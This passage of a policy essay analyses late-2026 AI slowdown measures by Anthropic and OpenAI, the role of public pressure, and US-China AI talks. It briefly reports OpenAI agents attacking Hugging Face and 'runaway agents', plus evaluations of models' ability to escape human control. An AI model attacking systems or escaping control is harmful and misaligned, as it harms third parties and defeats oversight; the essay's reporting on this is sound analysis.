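Then on 30 November Amodei announced the first measures that would slow Anthropic down. The company moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Amodei said no particular incident had caused the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic will also wait 14 days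 before using a new frontier model to help improve future ones, and the wait could grow (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*).

Six weeks is about a ninth of a year, and Amodei had said in September that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. If METR is right and Anthropic now makes two years' worth of its former progress every year, the company would still make about 21 months' worth in the following year even if it did nothing for six weeks. In practice, its staff can keep improving the models they have during that time.

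The 14-day wait has a small effect now but is better designed. If Anthropic produces a new frontier model every three months, two weeks lengthens the cycle by about 15%. If AI research later sped up enough to produce a new model every month, the same wait would lengthen the cycle by nearly half, and no more than 26 generations a year could ever build on one another. The rule would therefore slow Anthropic more as research got faster, which is when slowing down would matter most. However, researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait, and Anthropic can drop the rule at any time. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes these measures as "first steps" that the company hopes "to formalize over time".

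The second essay is mostly about a law Amodei wants, which would require companies to assess risks, submit to testing by the government or licensed outsiders, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also limit how fast AI systems could improve themselves, and block models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. He would leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness and let states go further than the federal law in most areas. Most companies had wanted relief from state laws in September, so his position on state laws makes a deal with Democrats in Congress easier.

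A few hours later, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Greg Brockman. It argues for building smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI wants AI companies to agree on these limits, with proven safeguards before each increase. Altman said the limits could rise as people grew more confident in safety measures (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

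Somebody would have to decide when that confidence was justified, and the companies have a strong incentive to feel confident early. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because a rule that forbids the next step until a company has demonstrated its safeguards would be a real limit if an independent body judged the demonstration. OpenAI also shelved a model in October after it failed the company's own safety tests, so its internal limits sometimes hold.

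Specialists who wanted a slowdown were not satisfied. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but thinks that making the risk very small would take an international agreement and many years of slowdown, rather than one or two. Lifland's group would rather pause AI research now and negotiate. Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

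Amodei's broader theory is that a leading company can get others to improve their practices by setting an example. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the tactic but objects that staying in the lead also pushes everyone to race faster. If Anthropic's own practices are still far from safe enough, rivals who copy both its caution and its speed may leave the world worse off. OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic on evaluators fits Amodei's theory, but new models also came out in November at a pace consistent with Mowshowitz's objection.

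Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the six-week delay. Perhaps shareholders think a careful company is worth more. They may also have judged that six weeks wouldn't matter commercially, in which case we can infer little from their reaction about how they would respond to a year's delay.

### How much was due to the public?

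The order of events is the best evidence available, and it gives the public only part of the credit.

| Step | Kind of step | Had it begun before Coxon resigned? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI slows work on Astra | Restraint by one company | Yes |
| METR works inside Anthropic | Access for outsiders | Yes, on 12 August |
| Anthropic and Accenture's partnership | Access and money | Announced afterwards |
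| White House accord | Joint promise | Announced afterwards |
| Anthropic's training delay and 14-day wait | Restraint by one company | Announced afterwards |
| OpenAI's limits on superintelligence | Proposal | Announced afterwards |

The timing of METR's work at Anthropic is the most telling evidence. METR's staff began the work nearly four weeks before Coxon resigned, although Anthropic's formal announcement of their employee-like access in October looks like a response to September's alarm. Their access may well have widened later. Even so, the most useful thing any company did in the autumn came from an arrangement that hardly any voters had heard of.

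Steps the companies took after the surge could also have had other causes. The Hugging Face attack and the acceleration of AI research frightened people inside the companies all summer, and would have continued to even if Coxon had resigned quietly. Nolan reports that by late November Anthropic was facing mounting criticism from AI safety specialists who had once been its closest allies. Anthropic recruits from this group, so their opinion matters to the company.

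The public's influence is easier to see in who joined and when. Employees had been asking for ways to slow down since July, but Musk had deliberately stayed out of such appeals until Americans were suddenly talking about extinction. Berkowitz describes a Saturday, 51 days before an election, when people were panicking about doom and legislators had noticed that they could win votes by cracking down. This doesn't prove that Musk or Hassabis responded to the panic, but it explains why four rivals agreed that day better than the technology does, since nothing about the models had changed that morning.

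The accord is probably the strongest evidence that public pressure had an effect. Trump did not want to slow AI down and had called the danger a hoax, yet within weeks he wanted to be photographed with a safety agreement. News of further security failures at AI companies also came out in those weeks and may have contributed. But if the failures themselves had worried him, he would have had more reason to ask for enforceable rules.

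The election explains less than Sacks suggested. If the September appeals had been a trick to influence the vote, the companies could have dropped the subject on 4 November. But Anthropic's most burdensome measures and OpenAI's proposal came almost four weeks later. The companies still had a political reason to look careful then, because a Democratic Congress was due to take office in January. That reason depended on their expecting a new law, and it would weaken if Congress failed to pass one.

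## Does public pressure help or hinder agreement between the United States and China?

Public pressure has probably helped get AI onto the agenda of talks between the United States and China, but it has had no visible effect on the terms. By early December 2026 the two governments had agreed on a regular dialogue, a channel for reporting incidents and an unwritten understanding about weapons. None of these limits how fast either country develops AI. American voters could make such a limit more likely by asking for one that binds both countries, but pressure for the United States to slow down alone might make a limit harder to negotiate.

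### Bargaining abroad and at home

In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a "two-level game". Leaders bargain with foreign governments, but they must also satisfy voters, legislators, companies and generals at home. A leader's "win-set", in Putnam's term, is the range of deals that enough of these people would accept. Two countries can reach a lasting agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

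Voters who want a deal can push a reluctant leader towards one, while voters who oppose concessions limit what a leader can accept. These limits can help a leader bargain, because the leader can truthfully warn that the legislature would reject larger concessions. But if both leaders face such limits, there may be no deal that both can accept.

For AI, much depends on what the public demands. If American voters want a slowdown whatever China does, Chinese negotiators can offer nothing and wait for the United States to slow down anyway. If voters would accept a slowdown only when China joins and inspectors can check compliance, American negotiators can offer a slowdown in exchange for China's and have a credible reason to refuse a vague promise. Pollsters rarely ask about this conditional slowdown. In a 2018 survey by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, Americans tended to agree both that their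 country should keep up with China in military AI and that it should work hard to cooperate with China, so a politician could honestly claim public support for either policy.

Putnam also pointed out that leaders can sign a deal in good faith and then fail to deliver it. A formal treaty would need two-thirds of the US Senate, which from January means at least eleven Republicans even if every Democrat votes for it. A president can do some things without the Senate. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the White House banned two Anthropic models for a couple of weeks, using export control law because there was no AI safety law. But the next president could abandon a limit imposed this way, so China would have reason to want a treaty.

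### The argument that China would win

The usual objection to an American slowdown is that China would take the lead. Trump made this objection when he rejected the September appeals. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said more specifically that American companies had to stay ahead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

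This is a reasonable argument against slowing down alone but a poor one against asking China to slow down too, which is how politicians often use it. In the race models, a government that fears catastrophe enough may prefer a joint pause to a race it expects to win, and it has to talk to its rival to find out whether the rival shares that preference.

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing. Such talk, they argued, encourages developers to cut corners on safety, makes cooperation look naive, and gives the other country a reason to start racing. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh found little evidence that the Chinese government was making an all-out push for superintelligence, despite American executives' claims.

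These papers mostly contain arguments about what race talk would do, not measurements of its effects. In one well-known historical case, American politicians, including John F. Kennedy, warned in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By the end of 1961, satellite photographs had shown that it had only a few and that the United States was ahead. Kennedy's government still built about a thousand new missiles, and the Soviet Union then built up its own. The public had been thoroughly alarmed about losing the race, and that kind of alarm makes restraint harder.

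### Do warnings persuade governments that AI is a weapon?

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays. He thought AI could match human researchers by 2027 and become superintelligent soon afterwards. He took loss of control seriously, but he expected superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage. He therefore wanted American companies to protect their secrets from Chinese spies and build a lead, part of which they could use to work on safety. He predicted the US government would take charge of developing superintelligence by 2027 or 2028.

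The congressional commission called for a Manhattan Project for AGI five months after Aschenbrenner's essays came out. By then the essays had circulated widely, and Ivanka Trump had publicly recommended them. But the commission was set up to study the security risks from China and had reason to suggest competing with it anyway, so the timing is weak evidence that the essays influenced its recommendation.

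Vice President JD Vance provides better evidence of how officials react to warnings. In May 2025 he told Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which a race between the United States and China can end in human extinction. Douthat asked whether the United States might ever have to pause. Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on and leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." *AI 2027* was meant to persuade readers that the race was too dangerous. Vance took the danger seriously, but he was still worried enough about China to doubt whether the United States should pause.

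Officials in both countries have now seen AI systems break into computer networks, so another public warning can't do much more damage by alerting them to the technology's military uses. How people phrase their warnings still matters, because a warning that presents China as the main danger gives officials a reason to speed up AI development.

### How much time a one-sided slowdown would buy

The United States can slow down alone only until China catches up, and its lead is short. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best downloadable model on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, the research group Epoch AI had estimated the cybersecurity gap at six to seven months.

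If American companies stopped completely and Chinese companies kept their pace, the Chinese companies would catch up in three months. If American companies halved their speed instead, it would take six months, during which they would do three months' less work on capabilities. However they spread out the slowdown, they could delay their work by about three months in total before losing the lead, or six to seven months by Epoch's estimate. Anthropic's six-week training delay is within both limits, but the extra "year or two" that Amodei hoped for exceeds them.

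These figures are rough, and the errors could go either way.

- American companies have stronger models that they haven't released, so their real lead is probably longer. But the Chinese company Alibaba also keeps its most powerful model closed, according to Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*.
- Chinese developers learn a good deal from American models and would probably slow down somewhat if there were nothing new to copy.
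- A model can be useful without being the best. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the safeguards on closed American models blocked the company's staff from using them in its defence. The staff used an open Chinese model instead, as Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, recounts.

Restricting China's access to chips could lengthen the American lead. Bessent said in November that China could buy nothing better than Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip, had ordered few of those, and was probably many years behind in making its own. But Roytburg lists looser chip controls among Xi Jinping's main requests in September. The controls therefore make it safer for the United States to slow down alone, but they also make it harder to agree with China on a joint slowdown, unless the United States is willing to trade some of them for limits it can verify.

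### What people in China think

Chinese people are much more positive about AI than Americans are. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents and 39% of Americans thought AI products did more good than harm. Ipsos reaches mostly urban, educated people in China, and respondents there may be guarded with pollsters. Still, the gap is large, and it fits Lundgren and Tallberg's finding that safety had no clear effect on which AI rules Chinese respondents preferred.

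People can like AI products and still want rules for them. After the pause letter of March 2023, a Beijing research centre led by the scientist Zeng Yi informally surveyed more than 500 people in China online. About 27% supported the letter's proposal to pause work on models more powerful than GPT-4, while over 90% wanted an ethics and safety framework for large models.

Some leading Chinese scientists are as worried as their Western colleagues. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, who won computer science's Turing Award, met Yoshua Bengio and other researchers in Beijing. They agreed on "red lines", including that no AI should copy or improve itself without human approval. Thorbecke reports that a Shanghai laboratory has since tested five leading open-weight models and found early signs of abilities that could lead to a loss of control. Tang Jie, a co-founder of the AI company Zhipu, recently said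 that making self-improving AI safe would require international cooperation.

Chinese companies have also become more careful. In the autumn Tencent published an 81-page safety report on its Hy4 model, including outside evaluations of the model's most serious risks, and DeepSeek paid outsiders to assess whether its V4 Pro could escape human control. Moonshot weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking abilities. Thorbecke contrasts these steps with an analysis that found published safety reports for only 3.6% of 857 model releases up to mid-September. She thinks both the debate abroad and pressure inside China contributed to the change.

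### How far the Chinese public can press its government

Chinese citizens can't vote out their leaders, but officials pay attention to discontent. For a 2016 study, Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu sent requests for help with welfare benefits to 2,103 county governments. Requests that hinted at collective action were 8 to 10 percentage points more likely to get a reply. The national government also dropped its zero-Covid policy within weeks of street protests in November 2022, although the virus was already spreading out of control.

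A Chinese equivalent of PauseAI is hard to imagine. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that censors left much criticism of the government online but deleted posts that might bring people together to act, even when those posts supported the government. Frontier AI is also a matter of national strategy, so county officials have no power to make concessions on it.

The Chinese government also uses public anger in its diplomacy. Jessica Chen Weiss showed in *Powerful Patriots* (2014) that the government allowed protests after American aircraft bombed its Belgrade embassy in 1999 but prevented them after a US spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001. In Putnam's terms, it chose each time whether to display a narrow win-set. If crowds in Shanghai demanded limits on AI, American officials would have to work out whether the protests were putting pressure on the government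 or the government had allowed them as a negotiating tactic.

Chinese leaders are more likely to accept limits because they are worried themselves than because of public pressure. Thorbecke points out that the Communist Party is obsessed with control and so has little reason to tolerate AI systems that nobody controls. In September the government published a new version of its AI safety framework that explicitly covers loss of control, and officials have since announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI systems.

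### How Chinese officials received the September appeals

In public, Chinese officials treated the American calls for a slowdown as an attack. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. A TechRadar article, *Pacing the Frontier* (not the employees' statement of the same name), reports that China also described the calls as part of a "Cold War playbook".

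Amodei had made this reaction easy. His essay warned of "grave danger" to Americans and everyone else if China took the lead, and his plan had democracies agree among themselves before approaching authoritarian governments. He needed to reassure Americans who feared that a slowdown would help China, but to a Chinese official the same passage reads like a request to accept second place permanently. It widened the range of agreements that could win domestic approval in the United States, but probably narrowed that range in China.

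Putnam's main example suggests how foreign pressure can work better. At the 1978 Bonn summit, West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to let domestic oil prices rise. Some officials in both governments already wanted these policies, and foreign demands helped them win the argument at home. American pressure could help China's safety researchers in the same way, but only if they can agree with it without looking disloyal.

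China seems to object more to Americans deciding what to do about AI risk than to the idea of AI risk itself. In July it launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Pakistan, a member, told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology".

### What the two governments agreed

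Shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington in September, Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue between the two countries, although the Biden administration had held AI talks with China in Geneva in May 2024. *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the White House announced the dialogue and a channel for AI incidents in a fact sheet after the summit. The two countries held further talks at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November.

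| Point | Who announced it | In writing? |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits (September) | Both governments | Yes |
| Channel for AI incidents (September) | Both governments | Yes |
| Calling AI "super intelligence" (September) | The White House | Yes, on the American side |
| AI "always under human control" (November) | China | Yes, in one line of its official summary |
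| Some "joint guardrails" (November) | Trump, to reporters | No |
| Humans involved in military decisions made with AI (November) | Bessent, on television | No |

The incident channel is the most practical of these measures, and some people have compared it to the Cold War hotline, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). It could stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI system for a deliberate attack. But the White House didn't say what counts as an incident or what each side would have to disclose. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

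The two governments gave different accounts of the September summit. Hours before it began, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. China's official summary said that Trump told Xi that AI "concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should cooperate more (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). The governments also differed over what to call AI. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", while China's foreign ministry said only that it "attaches importance" to Trump's choice of the term (CNA, *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI*, 2026).

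The understanding on weapons from Shenzhen is vaguer still. Bessent said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and in the same sentence that it shouldn't act alone in "major military actions". Only the first wording would clearly cover a drone choosing a target. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work, and Voice of America did not find it in any written statement released after the talks. The understanding also partly repeats what President Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

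In the same week as the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

### Did public concern play a part?

Some evidence suggests that public pressure affected the agenda of the Trump-Xi summit. On 14 September, two days after the AI executives called for a slowdown, Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda. According to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), the two leaders jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity for the first time at the summit. But those warnings came from executives and policymakers, and the incident channel is closer to what Amodei asked the UN for than to anything voters had demanded.

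Nothing in the agreements suggests that public pressure led to them. The US proposal concerned threats to national security, and OpenAI's runaway agents had given officials a good reason to want a hotline before most Americans had heard of Jacob Coxon. Trump's post suggests he didn't expect a deal on AI to win him votes, because he promised to change nothing instead of claiming credit for new limits.

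The best sign of public influence is Trump's remark about "joint guardrails" at a summit in November, two weeks after his party lost both chambers of Congress. But the remark is ambiguous evidence. He also warned at the summit that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), and he may have mentioned guardrails because leaders like to have something to announce at summits.

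Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If they put the understanding on weapons in writing there, Trump would face little opposition at home, since voters in both parties strongly favour keeping AI under human control. A limit on the speed of AI development would be much harder for him to accept, because voters split almost evenly on the idea when a pollster mentions the risk of falling behind.
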